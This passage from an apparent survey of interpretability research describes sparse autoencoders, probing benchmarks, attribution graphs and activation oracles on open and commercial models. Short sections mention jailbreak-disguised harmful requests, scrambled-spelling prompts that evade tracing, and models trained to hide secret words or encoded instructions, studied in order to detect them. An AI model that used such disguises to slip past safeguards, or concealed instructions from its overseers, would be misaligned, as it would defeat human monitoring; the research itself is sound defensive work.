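In December 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) announced Gemma Scope 2, which covers all sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The project stored about 110 petabytes of data, five times as much as the first Gemma Scope, and trained over a trillion parameters. Its lead author, Callum McDougall, had also worked on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet paper.

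Gemma Scope 2 includes tools that Anthropic had developed for tracing computations across layers. Some of these tools learn features that span several layers, and the simplest way to train them takes four times as much computation when the number of layers doubles. McDougall and colleagues avoided much of this computation by skipping inactive features and by starting from SAEs they had already trained on single layers. Even so, they trained the most computationally demanding type only for the two smallest models.

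Using a trained SAE takes far less computing power than training one. Google DeepMind's instructions show how to load one in a few lines of code, and the company recommends dictionaries of about 64,000 or 256,000 features for most purposes. At 32-bit precision, the SAE in the worked example would take up about 2 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary graphics card. Researchers have begun to build on the suite. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) uses it to study how further training changes a model's internals.

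However, the company decides which models and layers to cover, and what the dictionaries are trained to optimise. Any flaw in the standard recipe would affect everyone who relies on the release. Lieberum and colleagues wrote that researchers had no agreed measure of an SAE's quality, and McDougall and colleagues repeated this a year later. Researchers had also not yet established whether SAEs beat simpler methods at practical tasks.

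### Which models researchers can open

The questions a researcher can study depend on how much a developer releases. Weights are enough for probing, patching and training an SAE. Checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, show when a feature or circuit appeared, and the training data can show where it came from.

| Model family | Developer | Weights | Training checkpoints | Training data |
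|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | OpenAI | Yes | No | No |
| Pythia | EleutherAI | Yes | Yes, 154 per model | Yes, in the original order |
| OLMo | Allen Institute for AI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gemma | Google DeepMind | Yes | No | No |
| Llama | Meta | Yes, with licence conditions | No | No |
| Qwen | Alibaba | Yes, for most models | No | No |

GPT-2 small remains popular partly because it runs on a laptop, but it has only 124 million parameters and cannot hold a conversation. EleutherAI designed Pythia for research on how models develop. It trained models of different sizes on the same data in the same order, so a researcher can check whether a circuit forms at the same point in a small model and a larger one. The OLMo models are similarly open and more capable.

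Gemma, Llama and Qwen are more useful for studying chat behaviour because their developers release versions trained to follow instructions. Gemma has the best supply of ready-made SAEs. Llama 3.1 goes up to 405 billion parameters, and Qwen comes in many sizes, which helps researchers test whether a result holds as models grow. Outsiders can't trace a behaviour in any of the three back to the original training data.

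Company staff can have all of this for the models people use, but they may not be free to share what they find. Templeton and colleagues withheld the size of Claude 3 Sonnet, left the units off some graphs and used a simplified version of the way the model splits text into tokens. They gave safety and competition as reasons.

Gao and colleagues released their code, a full set of SAEs for GPT-2 small and an online viewer for the GPT-4 features. Outsiders can look up which texts activate a GPT-4 feature but cannot switch the feature off and see what happens, so they cannot run the causal check that made the Arabic feature convincing.

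### Shared computing and shared dictionaries

The US National Science Foundation funds the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a computing facility for interpretability research led by David Bau's group at Northeastern University. NDIF helps researchers who can download a model's weights but lack the hardware to run it. At 16 bits per parameter, Llama 3.1 405B takes up 810 gigabytes, which is more than ten 80-gigabyte chips can hold.

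Researchers use NDIF through NNsight, a free Python library. To patch the Eiffel Tower sentence from earlier, a researcher writes the steps as a short program. NNsight sends the program to NDIF, which already has the model loaded and returns only the requested results. The same code works on a small model on the researcher's own computer, so they can test it before joining a queue for the large one.

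This arrangement suits patching, steering and probing, which need short runs of a large model. It is less suited to training an SAE, which needs billions of activations and would tie up the shared hardware. NDIF also can't host Claude or GPT-4, because their developers don't release the weights.

Neuronpedia addresses a different problem, the difficulty of searching a dictionary of a million features. Johnny Lin and Joseph Bloom announced the website in March 2024 as a platform for SAE research. Each feature's page gives a description and the text that activates it most strongly, and visitors need only a browser. The site hosts a demonstration of Gemma Scope 2, and McDougall and colleagues credit Lin, Bloom and Curt Tigges with building tools for it and helping to write teaching materials.

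Google DeepMind provides notebooks that teach people to use its SAEs and train their own. It has also published Mishax, the internal tool it used to read activations from Gemma 3. A student can now experiment on a feature without training anything. However, most of the descriptions on Neuronpedia are generated automatically and share the weaknesses of the scores described above.

### How much the gap matters

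One concern about the gap is that methods may work differently on large models than on small ones. Anthropic described its work on Claude 3 Sonnet as a scientific risk because a method that worked on a one-layer model might have failed on a large one. The method did work, which is mildly reassuring for people who develop methods on small models. But Gao and colleagues found that for larger models in the GPT-4 family, dictionaries had to be larger to reach the same accuracy, and accuracy improved more slowly as the dictionaries grew. Results from a small model may therefore overstate how well the method will work on a frontier model.

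Small models also lack some of the behaviours that researchers want to study. GPT-2 small, for example, cannot plan a deception or recognise a safety test. Larger open-weight models narrow this part of the gap for researchers who have the hardware to run them.

The opposing view is that much useful interpretability research never needed much computing power. To build a probe, a researcher might run 2,000 sentences of 30 tokens each through a model with 8 billion parameters. That takes about 10¹⁵ operations, or two to three seconds on an H100, and is 80,000 times less computation than the SAE in the worked example required. The probe has about 4,000 weights. Finding a steering direction takes a similar amount of computation. A group with one good graphics card can run hundreds of such experiments, and its main constraint will be the time it takes to design good tests.

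The computing gap for SAEs has partly closed, because a company can pay to train a dictionary once and thousands of people can use it. Access to models is the harder limit. With more chips, university groups could train better dictionaries for Llama or Qwen, but they still could not repeat Templeton and colleagues' experiments on Claude 3 Sonnet.

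## 2025: tests against simpler methods

By the end of 2024, companies had trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4, but few researchers had checked whether SAE features outperformed simpler methods on practical tasks. Google DeepMind's free Gemma Scope SAEs made such checks affordable. Between January and April 2025, groups at Stanford, MIT and DeepMind and a large academic collaboration published comparisons, and the simpler methods did better in most of them.

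### Steering and detecting 500 concepts

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford-led study, compared SAEs with about a dozen other methods on two tasks. In the detection task, a method had to tell whether a passage contained a concept such as the Golden Gate Bridge. In the steering task, it had to make a model work the concept into its answer to an unrelated instruction. The team used two layers each of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, with 500 concepts per layer taken from the descriptions of Gemma Scope features on Neuronpedia.

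Most of the rival methods need labelled examples, so a language model wrote 144 for each concept, half with the concept and half without. These cost less than a cent per concept. The simplest rival, difference in means, subtracts one average activation from another:

*w* = mean(*h* with the concept) − mean(*h* without it)

The simpler method detects the concept by measuring how far a new activation points along *w*, and steers by adding a multiple of *w* to the activations. An SAE uses a feature's encoder direction to detect the concept and its decoder direction to steer.

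For steering, a language model graded each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept (*c*), following the instruction (*i*) and fluency (*f*). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/*c* + 1/*i* + 1/*f*)

An answer with grades of 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5. A zero on any grade makes the whole score zero, so a model gets no credit for incoherent text about bridges.

| Method | Detection (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) | Steering (0 to 2) |
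|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | Not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, the team's own method | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE, feature chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, feature chosen with the labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | Not tested |

Even a method that only counts words detected concepts far better than an SAE feature chosen by its description. Choosing the feature with labelled examples instead closed most of that gap, which suggests that many of the descriptions were wrong or too narrow, but it didn't improve steering. Similarly, the linear probe was among the best methods for detecting concepts but one of the worst for steering.

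Wu and colleagues accepted that the automated descriptions were partly to blame, because such descriptions tend to cover single words and miss more abstract ideas. The SAEs were also a poor fit for the 2B chat model, because the team had to use ones trained on the version from before chat training.

In a partial rebuttal, *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) of the Technical University of Denmark relabelled Gemma Scope features with the tags that people put on their Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball". They kept the 50 best matches between features and tags, and tuned the steering strength separately for each. On several of the forums, SAE steering then did about as well as LoRA had in AxBench. Prompting still scored highest, and its scores rose too, perhaps because the simpler labels were easier for the model to interpret.

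Jørgensen and Hansen changed the original test by using different layers and steering only towards concepts that the SAE seemed to represent well. Someone with a particular concept in mind can't select concepts this way. Still, their result shows that poor labels had hidden some of what SAEs can do. *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) uses sparse features to steer answers towards six levels of thinking, from remembering to creating. Under AxBench's scoring, its method beat other steering methods on five of the six levels, though sometimes by as little as 1.399 to 1.389.

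### Probing with scarce, noisy or shifted data

The theoretical case for SAEs was stronger in probing. An ordinary probe on a large model has thousands of inputs and can fit chance patterns in its training data. A probe that uses a few meaningful features is less able to do this, which should help when the data are poor.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with simpler methods on 113 yes-or-no datasets, with questions such as whether a headline made the front page. They ran each text through Gemma 2 9B and an SAE, found the 16 or 128 features whose average strength differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples, and fitted a linear classifier to those features. For comparison, they trained five standard classifiers on the model's raw activations.

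If researchers try many SAEs and report whichever does best on the test data, some will beat other methods by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues avoided this by using separate validation data to pick a method for each dataset, as a practitioner would. They then compared test results with and without SAE probes among the options. With plenty of data, they selected an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and including SAE probes made the average test result slightly worse.

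SAEs gave no meaningful average improvement when the team cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one answer as rare as 5%, or flipped up to half the labels at random. On eight datasets where the test texts differed from the training texts, for example in language, SAE probes often did worse than ordinary ones. One feature detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with a score of 0.99, but it didn't respond to the French translation, and its score fell to 0.64.

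In October 2024, Anthropic researchers reported a slight advantage for SAE probes on a single dataset. They used each feature's highest value anywhere in the text, and treated the raw activations the same way for comparison. Kantamneni and colleagues found that raw activations work badly when handled this way. When they gave only the SAE probes access to the whole text, SAE probes won on 19.6% of datasets, up from 2.2%. The figure dropped to 8.7% once they added an ordinary probe that learns which words to attend to, so more than half of the apparent wins had come from a weak baseline.

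### DeepMind's test on harmful requests

The MIT study came out of the MATS training programme, and two of its five authors, Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan, also worked on the DeepMind test. The agreement between the two studies is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected teams would be. The Stanford, MIT and DeepMind tests also all used Gemma Scope, so a flaw in those SAEs could have affected every result. However, Kantamneni and colleagues repeated their main experiments on Llama 3.1 8B with SAEs from another source.

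Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues published DeepMind's results in March 2025. They wanted a task that people cared about and that could be described without mentioning interpretability, so they chose detecting prompts in which a user asks for help with something harmful.

The training data combined harmful requests with ordinary ones. The team disguised some of the harmful requests with jailbreaks, text meant to trick a model into complying. They made others harmless, for example by asking only how many words the request contained. The final test used new datasets and new jailbreaks. If SAE features matched the model's real concepts, a probe using a few of them should still have worked well on the new data.

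An ordinary linear probe on Gemma 2 9B scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and about 0.999 on new ones. The best single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. A probe with about 20 features fit it but did distinctly worse on the new prompts. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap. The team also trained a probe on the SAE's full reconstruction of the activations. It scored only 0.002 below the ordinary probe on familiar prompts but 0.048 below it on new ones, which suggests that the reconstruction had lost relevant information.

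DeepMind's team then made fundamental SAE research a lower priority. Smith and colleagues said this experiment alone wouldn't have changed their minds. They also cited the results from Stanford and MIT, a failed attempt to remove dangerous knowledge with SAEs, and the shortage of clear successes. They reasoned that if SAEs were a big step forward, it shouldn't be so hard to find tasks where SAEs beat simpler methods. The team had put substantial resources into Gemma Scope, so it had good reason to hope for a better result.

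In the discussion that followed, Marks objected that even an SAE that decomposed activations perfectly might do poorly in this comparison. In his view, the experiment instead tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts. He thought a fairer test would let people read the feature descriptions and decide which features a classifier may use.

Kantamneni and colleagues had tried something similar, using OpenAI's o1 model instead of a person. The model ranked eight features by relevance, and the researchers dropped the lowest-ranked ones. On two tasks this raised the score on shifted data by 0.024 and 0.052, much less than the shift had lowered it.

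Another commenter pointed out that the labels reflect people's idea of harm, which may differ from the model's. On this view, a better test would be to predict what the model will do, such as whether it will refuse. A member of DeepMind's team replied to Marks that the size of the gap still counted against SAEs, because either the model has no single concept of harmful intent or the SAEs failed to find it, and either way SAEs are a poor tool for this job.

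Other defenders argued that SAEs are mainly useful for discovering things nobody thought to look for, since researchers don't have to choose a question in advance, as they do with a probe. For example, DeepMind's team found in this project that an SAE feature for question marks separated their harmless prompts from the harmful ones, because only the harmless set contained questions. They corrected the data, which probably helped the ordinary probe as well.

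The MIT team had a similar case. One feature seemed to respond to ungrammatical sentences but often didn't match the labels in a widely used grammar dataset. When the researchers used three language models to relabel 1,000 of the sentences, the majority label differed from the dataset's for 25% of them. An ordinary probe also flagged the mislabelled sentences, but the team checked this only after the SAE had revealed the problem. Finding a known problem is easier than discovering it, so the result doesn't settle whether SAEs are better at discovery. Auditing games are a stronger test because the investigators don't know beforehand what is wrong with the model.

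### High scores for untrained models

Researchers had missed these weaknesses partly because SAEs could easily score well on the usual metrics. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, a team at the University of Bristol trained SAEs on Pythia models and on versions of them with all the weights replaced by random numbers of a similar size. A language model described 100 features from each SAE, then used the descriptions to judge which words activated each feature. For the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped.

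A random network has learned nothing, but it still turns each word into a fairly consistent vector. An SAE can therefore find features that each fire on a single word, which makes them very easy to describe. The Bristol team found that features in the random models tended to fire on one word or a few. In the trained model, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of words, which suggests more abstract content. Measuring this variety can help distinguish trained models from random ones, which the average description score cannot do. The problem was less severe in small models, where the random versions scored lower than the trained ones.

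In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested SAEs on artificial data whose true features they knew. In the version presented at ICML, three of four SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of the true features, even though their reconstructions explained about 71% of the variance.

The score on which OpenAI's GPT-4 SAE reached 98.2% can also hide how much a model's performance suffers. If *L* is the model's prediction error, the score is

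share recovered = (*L* with zeros − *L* with the SAE) / (*L* with zeros − *L* of the original)

Suppose a model's error is 2.0, and it rises to 2.2 when the SAE's output replaces the activations and to 12 when zeros do. The SAE then scores 98%, because it avoids 9.8 of the 10 points of error that the zeros add. But the last small reductions in error take the most computing power to achieve. If training a model to an error of 2.0 takes ten times as much computing power as training one to 2.2, the SAE's output reduces the model's performance to that of one trained with a tenth of the computing power. OpenAI's SAE for GPT-4 caused a drop of about this size. Anyone who inspects a model only through such an SAE will miss whatever lowers the error from 2.2 to 2.0.

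In *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), Matthew Chen, Joshua Engels and Max Tegmark at MIT fine-tuned the model to work with a fixed SAE. This cut this performance loss by 30–55%, according to IAIFI, an institute for AI and physics. The drawback is that the SAE then describes a slightly different model from the original.

### A shared benchmark

Each of these studies had its own tasks and scoring. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), proposed a common set. Its 23 authors came from universities and independent groups, none from a frontier company. They tested methods on open-weight models from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B, and kept some test data private so that nobody could tune a method to it.

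The first half of the benchmark asks how well a method finds circuits. The researchers keep a circuit *C* and replace everything outside it with activations from an altered input. They then measure how strongly the model prefers the right answer, *m*:

faithfulness = (*m* of the circuit − *m* of an empty circuit) / (*m* of the full model − *m* of an empty circuit)

A value of 1 means the circuit behaves like the full model. Mueller and colleagues calculate this value for circuits of many sizes and report the average distance from 1, so lower scores are better.

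The best method overall was a faster approximation of activation patching. Exact patching needs a separate run for each connection in the model. The approximation uses the slope of the output with respect to each activation *a*:

estimated effect = (*a* in the altered run − *a* in the original run) × slope

If an activation changes from 2 to 5 and the slope is −0.4, the estimated effect is −1.2. A few runs give estimates for every connection. Because the slope can change between the two inputs, the winning version averages it over five steps from one to the other. Nanda had proposed the basic approximation in 2023, and Michael Hanna and two other academic researchers had added the averaging.

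On the indirect-object task, where lower scores are better, the winning method scored 0.03 in GPT-2 small, close to exact patching at 0.02 and far better than random circuits at 0.75. In the small Qwen model it scored 0.02, while exact patching scored 0.49. Mueller and colleagues suggest that exact patching did worse because it was too slow to run on as many examples. It also tests connections one at a time, so it can miss their combined effects.

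The second half uses interchange interventions to test whether a method can find where a model stores one step of a calculation. Adding 17 and 25, for example, might involve carrying a one, while adding 30 and 47 doesn't. If the method has found the activations that hold the carry, copying them from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 42 to 32.

Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues had developed to find variables spread over many neurons, did best. One task was to find where Gemma 2 2B stores the position of the right answer to a multiple-choice question. Averaged over layers, swaps had the predicted effect 77% of the time with DAS, 63% with selected neurons and 51% with selected SAE features. DAS had an advantage because it learns its directions from the proposed algorithm. The comparison between neurons and SAE features is fairer because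 the researchers selected both in the same way, and SAE features were generally no better. The researchers found no convincing evidence with any method that the models use a carry when adding, so the models may add in some other way.

Later in 2025, the BlackboxNLP workshop ran a competition on the benchmark. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report that one team improved on DAS by adding non-linear functions. On the task of finding where Llama stores a city's continent, this raised the success rate from 75% to 84%. But a flexible enough function can learn the variable itself instead of finding it in the model, the same problem Hewitt and Liang found in large probes. In the competition's circuits half, combinations of existing methods did well, but the winner depended on the measure.

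### A different measure of progress

Most earlier SAE papers had judged success by how accurately and sparsely an SAE reconstructed activations. The MIT team argued in *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* that without a measurable improvement on a useful real-world task, it isn't clear whether a method is making progress. DeepMind's team reached the same view and advised SAE researchers to spend less effort on reconstruction and more on the faults that limit SAEs in practice.

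One such fault is feature absorption, in which a general feature fails to activate in some cases because a more specific one has taken them over. Smith and colleagues thought a newer design, the Matryoshka SAE, had made substantial progress on this problem. There is little evidence so far that better designs lead to better probes. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs from 2023 and 2024, including Matryoshka, and found that probes improved slightly with newer designs, but the trend was not statistically significant.

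The new standard also had implications beyond SAEs. Marks argued that when prompting or a plain classifier does a job better, people should usually become less confident in interpretability as a whole. He counted most linear probes as plain classifiers because their users rarely try to understand the direction the probe finds. MIB only partly meets the standard because it tests whether methods can locate a mechanism, and using that mechanism takes further work.

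DeepMind kept SAEs as one tool among several and released Gemma Scope 2 nine months later. DeepMind's most useful finding for safety may have been how well ordinary probes worked. University groups had used these probes for a decade, and Smith and colleagues now expected that they could monitor frontier models for unsafe behaviour with little compute.

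## 2025 and 2026: company methods rebuilt on open models

In March 2025, the same month DeepMind's team made SAE research a lower priority, Anthropic published two papers based on a close relative of the SAE. The papers showed how features combine to produce an answer, which an SAE alone does not reveal. Within months, outside groups were running the method on open-weight models. Another family of methods for turning activations into words began outside the large companies and has since moved back and forth between them and independent researchers.

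### Transcoders and the replacement model

An SAE describes the activations at one point in a model. To trace a circuit, researchers also need to know how a feature in one layer affects a feature in a later one. The MLPs in between make this difficult because an MLP neuron's response to one feature depends on which others are present, so the effect of a "Texas" feature on an "Austin" feature varies from input to input.

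A transcoder avoids this problem. It learns to predict an MLP's output from its input, using a few features from a large dictionary. After training, it can replace the MLP, and each feature adds a fixed direction to the output in proportion to the feature's strength.

Anthropic had based its own method of tracing connections on the one in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), which credits a discussion with Anthropic's Joshua Batson as the inspiration for the project. Two of its three researchers, Jacob Dunefsky and Philippe Chlenski, had grants from AI safety funders, and the third was Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. Yale University supplied the computing power.

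Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a cross-layer transcoder, whose features can contribute to the MLP output in their own layer and in every later layer. If *a*₁ stands for the feature strengths in layer 1, *a*₂ for those in layer 2 and so on, the predicted MLP output in layer 3 is

*ŷ*₃ = *D*₁₃*a*₁ + *D*₂₃*a*₂ + *D*₃₃*a*₃

Each *D* is a matrix of directions, and *D*₁₃ holds the directions that layer 1's features add in layer 3. As with an SAE, training penalises prediction errors and active features.

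The cross-layer design makes circuits shorter. Given "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders produced a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder replaced the chain with features in layer 1.

Replacing all of a model's MLPs in this way produces what Anthropic calls a replacement model. Ameisen and colleagues built one for an 18-layer research model and another, with up to 30 million features, for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. The best replacement for the 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test excluded prompts on which the original was wrong or more than 80% confident, so easy cases did not inflate the figure. Still, a replacement model that disagrees with the original on half of these prompts is a poor basis for explaining any particular answer.

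To study one prompt, the researchers build a local replacement model. They add back the transcoder's error at every point and fix the attention patterns at their values in the original model. The output then matches the original model's exactly, but only because the added errors correct for everything the transcoder gets wrong, so the match isn't evidence that the features explain the answer.

### How an attribution graph works

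An attribution graph is a diagram of the local replacement model's computation on one prompt. Its nodes are the active features, the input tokens, the error terms and the possible outputs. With the attention patterns fixed, one feature's direct effect on another is a simple product:

edge from *s* to *t* = (strength of *s*) × (weight from *s* to *t*)

The weight adds up every direct route from *s* to *t*, including routes through attention heads. In an invented example, a "say Austin" feature has three inputs. A "Texas" feature with strength 5 and weight 0.4 contributes 2, a "capital" feature with strength 3 and weight 0.5 contributes 1.5, and an error term contributes 0.5. The total is 4, which is the strength of "say Austin" if it exceeds the feature's threshold.

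Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers prune the graph. They first ignore the signs of the edges and express each one as a share of its target's total input. Here "Texas" supplies 50%, "capital" 37.5% and the error term 12.5%. If a "Dallas" feature supplies 60% of the input to "Texas", its influence on "say Austin" by that route is 0.6 × 0.5, or 30%. If the matrix *A* holds all these shares, the influence of every node on every other, over paths of any length, is

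*B* = *A* + *A*² + *A*³ + … = (*I* − *A*)⁻¹ − *I*

where *I* is the identity matrix. The researchers keep the nodes with the most influence on the output. With the default settings, this removes about nine nodes in ten while reducing the behaviour explained by about 20%. Hundreds of nodes often remain, and researchers group similar ones by hand.

### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". It could have memorised the connection between the two cities or worked out that the state is Texas.

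The graph suggested that the model reached the answer by two paths. In one, Dallas features activated Texas features, which combined with features for capitals to promote "Austin". The other was a shortcut that did not pass through Texas. When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features in the real model, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they then suppressed the Texas features and activated California features found with a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence for the intermediate step because the graph predicted a specific new answer, not just a worse one.

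Their second example was a rhyme. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Haiku wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Suppressing these features and activating one for "green" changed the probability of the final word, but only when the researchers intervened at the line break. They found planning features like these in about half the poems they examined.

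Ameisen and colleagues also traced how Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path computed the answer's last digit, 5, while others estimated its size, and the results combined to give 95. This division of work may explain why the MIB benchmark found no convincing evidence that models carry a one, although MIB tested different models. When the researchers suppressed the features for a final 6, Haiku answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 and kept the original tens digit. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a final 9 should have given 92, but Haiku answered 91.

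Lindsey and colleagues estimated that their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They were judging their own method, and they chose their published examples from the successes.

### Doubts about faithfulness

A replacement model can produce the right answer by a different mechanism from the original. Ameisen and colleagues checked how well one feature's influence on another in the graph predicted the effect of removing the first feature from the original model, and found a correlation of 0.72. When they made the same changes to both models, the effects one layer later were similar, at about 0.8 on a scale where 1 means the same direction, but the differences grew considerably over later layers.

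The shorter graphs can also leave out real steps. With ordinary transcoders, the graph for the Copenhagen prompt showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other across layers, but the cross-layer graph did not. If these features also reinforce each other in the original model, the cross-layer graph is easier to read but less faithful.

The suppression experiments are a weaker check than they appear, because the researchers usually changed several features at once and chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect. Their procedure also holds the activations in that range at fixed values, which guarantees some of the effects the graph predicts. Lindsey and colleagues therefore gave most weight to changes in the model's output, such as the switch to "Sacramento".

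Fixing the attention patterns also leaves them unexplained. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph traces the answer "Sally" back to the earlier "Sally" but does not show why the model attended to it. Anthropic had explained this in 2021 with induction heads, and Ameisen and colleagues conceded that the new method could be seen as a step backwards in such cases.

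The graphs were also less useful for unusual prompts. When the team disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error terms, so they could not trace what had triggered the model's refusal. Attempts to get around a model's safeguards often use prompts like this, which limits how much the graphs can help with one of the problems safety teams care about most.

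### Gemma, Llama and Qwen

Two months after the papers, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free library for making attribution graphs of open-weight models. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski developed it as Anthropic Fellows. Hanna was also one of the academic researchers who developed the circuit-finding method that did best on MIB. The first examples used Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, and the Gemma graphs used transcoders that Google DeepMind, a rival of Anthropic, had trained for Gemma Scope. Decode Research built a version for people who don't write code.

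In August 2025, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues published a joint account of replications and extensions. Its 18 authors came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode. Lin (2025) announced it, along with open cross-layer transcoders and code for training more, in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*. The list of open problems published earlier that year had not included a joint experiment of this kind.

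OpenMOSS, a team at Fudan University, addressed the missing attention step, which Ameisen and colleagues had called one of the most important limitations to fix. The team extended the graphs with sparse components that replace the attention layers, much as transcoders replace the MLPs. A graph can then show which features led the model to attend to a particular position. Neuronpedia offers these graphs, including a version of the Dallas example, for Qwen3-1.7B, a model far smaller than Haiku.

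Training transcoders is still expensive, which makes it hard for outsiders to study a new model. *CLT-Forge* (2026) provides a library for training cross-layer transcoders and producing graphs from them. Its funders include the German research ministry, Schmidt Sciences and two donors active in AI safety, so the work no longer depends on a company's budget. However, nobody outside Anthropic can test whether the published account of Haiku is right.

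### OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers

OpenAI tried to avoid the faithfulness problem by training a model that is easier to understand. *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits*, published in November 2025 and since listed among Neuronpedia's projects, describes transformers in which nearly all the weights are zero. Each neuron connects to only a few others, so there are fewer connections to trace.

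The researchers gave these models simple tasks, such as closing a Python string with the matching quotation mark, and removed every part that a task didn't need. The remaining circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with similar prediction error, and people could follow them from input to output.

A circuit found this way is part of the model itself, so researchers don't have to check whether a replacement model behaves the same way. But sparser weights made the models less capable. Larger models improved the trade-off between capability and interpretability, but the team had not managed to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. The approach also explains a newly trained model rather than the ones people already use, although the researchers had early results on linking the two.

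### Reading activations as words

Attribution graphs take hours of expert work to read. A quicker approach is to turn an activation into words. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* explains the simplest version, the logit lens, which the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. A transformer's last step multiplies the final activation by a matrix *W* to give every token a score. The logit lens applies the same step to an activation *h* from an earlier layer:

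logit lens(*h*) = softmax(*W* · norm(*h*))

Here norm rescales the activation and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is what the model would predict if it stopped at that layer. But the logit lens assumes that all layers represent information in the same way, and it often gives meaningless words for early layers. Researchers at EleutherAI and several universities developed the tuned lens, which learns a correction for each layer.

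Other researchers looked for answers longer than one token. SelfIE, from Columbia University, and Patchscopes, from Google and Tel Aviv University, insert an activation into a language model while it processes another prompt, so that the model's output describes the activation. LatentQA, from the University of California, Berkeley, goes further by training a model to answer questions about activations.

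### Activation oracles

In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen, Chua and colleagues trained LatentQA models on a wider range of tasks. Adam Karvonen led the work as a MATS fellow, with collaborators at the non-profit Truthful AI, three universities and Anthropic. An activation oracle takes one or more activation vectors and a question in ordinary English, and produces a text answer.

The oracle is a copy of the model under study with some further training. Its prompt contains a placeholder for each activation, followed by a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" Early in the oracle's own processing, the researchers add the activation *v* to the vector *h* that is already at the placeholder:

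*h′* = *h* + ‖*h*‖ × *v* / ‖*v*‖

The double bars denote length. If *h* has length 10 and *v* has length 50, the formula shrinks *v* to length 10 before adding it, so activations from different sources are all added at a suitable scale.

The oracles learned from about a million training examples to answer questions about a chatbot's hidden instructions, classify texts, and predict the words before or after the ones that produced an activation. Training took 10 hours on one H100 for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The single SAE in the earlier worked example would take about five times as long, so university groups can afford this method.

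In one test, Gemma 2 9B models had learned to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle identified the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. In another, a Llama model followed encoded instructions that it would not reveal, and the oracle scored 59%, only slightly above the earlier methods' 52%. Across four such tasks, the oracles matched or beat every earlier method that used the model's internals, and on three of the four they also matched or beat the methods that only prompt the model.

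An oracle might answer a question well by reconstructing the original text from an activation and reading the answer there, with no insight into anything else the model represents. Researchers call this text inversion. To test for it, Karvonen and colleagues trained models on facts about 100 fictional people, then gave the models only a name. If a model had learned that Maria Silva's favourite food is pizza, for example, the input would include her name but not the food, so an oracle that recovered only the text would not find the answer there.

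Oracle training raised accuracy on open-weight models from about 5% to about 14%. On Claude Haiku 3.5, accuracy reached 35%. The oracles therefore recovered some information that was not in the text, though most of their answers were wrong. They were also not trained to express uncertainty and often answered confidently when they had little evidence.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) still identifies text inversion as a reason oracles are hard to evaluate. It proposes better training conversations, activations from several layers at once, text that the studied model wrote, and a stronger signal at the placeholders. The researchers expected the largest gains to come from a better training task that doesn't need labelled answers.

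### Natural language autoencoders

Three of Karvonen's Anthropic collaborators went on to lead a project that provided such a task. One was Subhash Kantamneni, who had earlier led the MIT study that found little benefit from SAE probes. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained a pair of language models to translate activations into English and back:

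1. The verbalizer receives one activation *h* and writes a short description of it, up to a few paragraphs long.
2. The reconstructor receives only the description and produces a new activation, *ĥ*.
3. Training rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that make *ĥ* close to *h*, and adjusts the reconstructor to reduce the remaining error.

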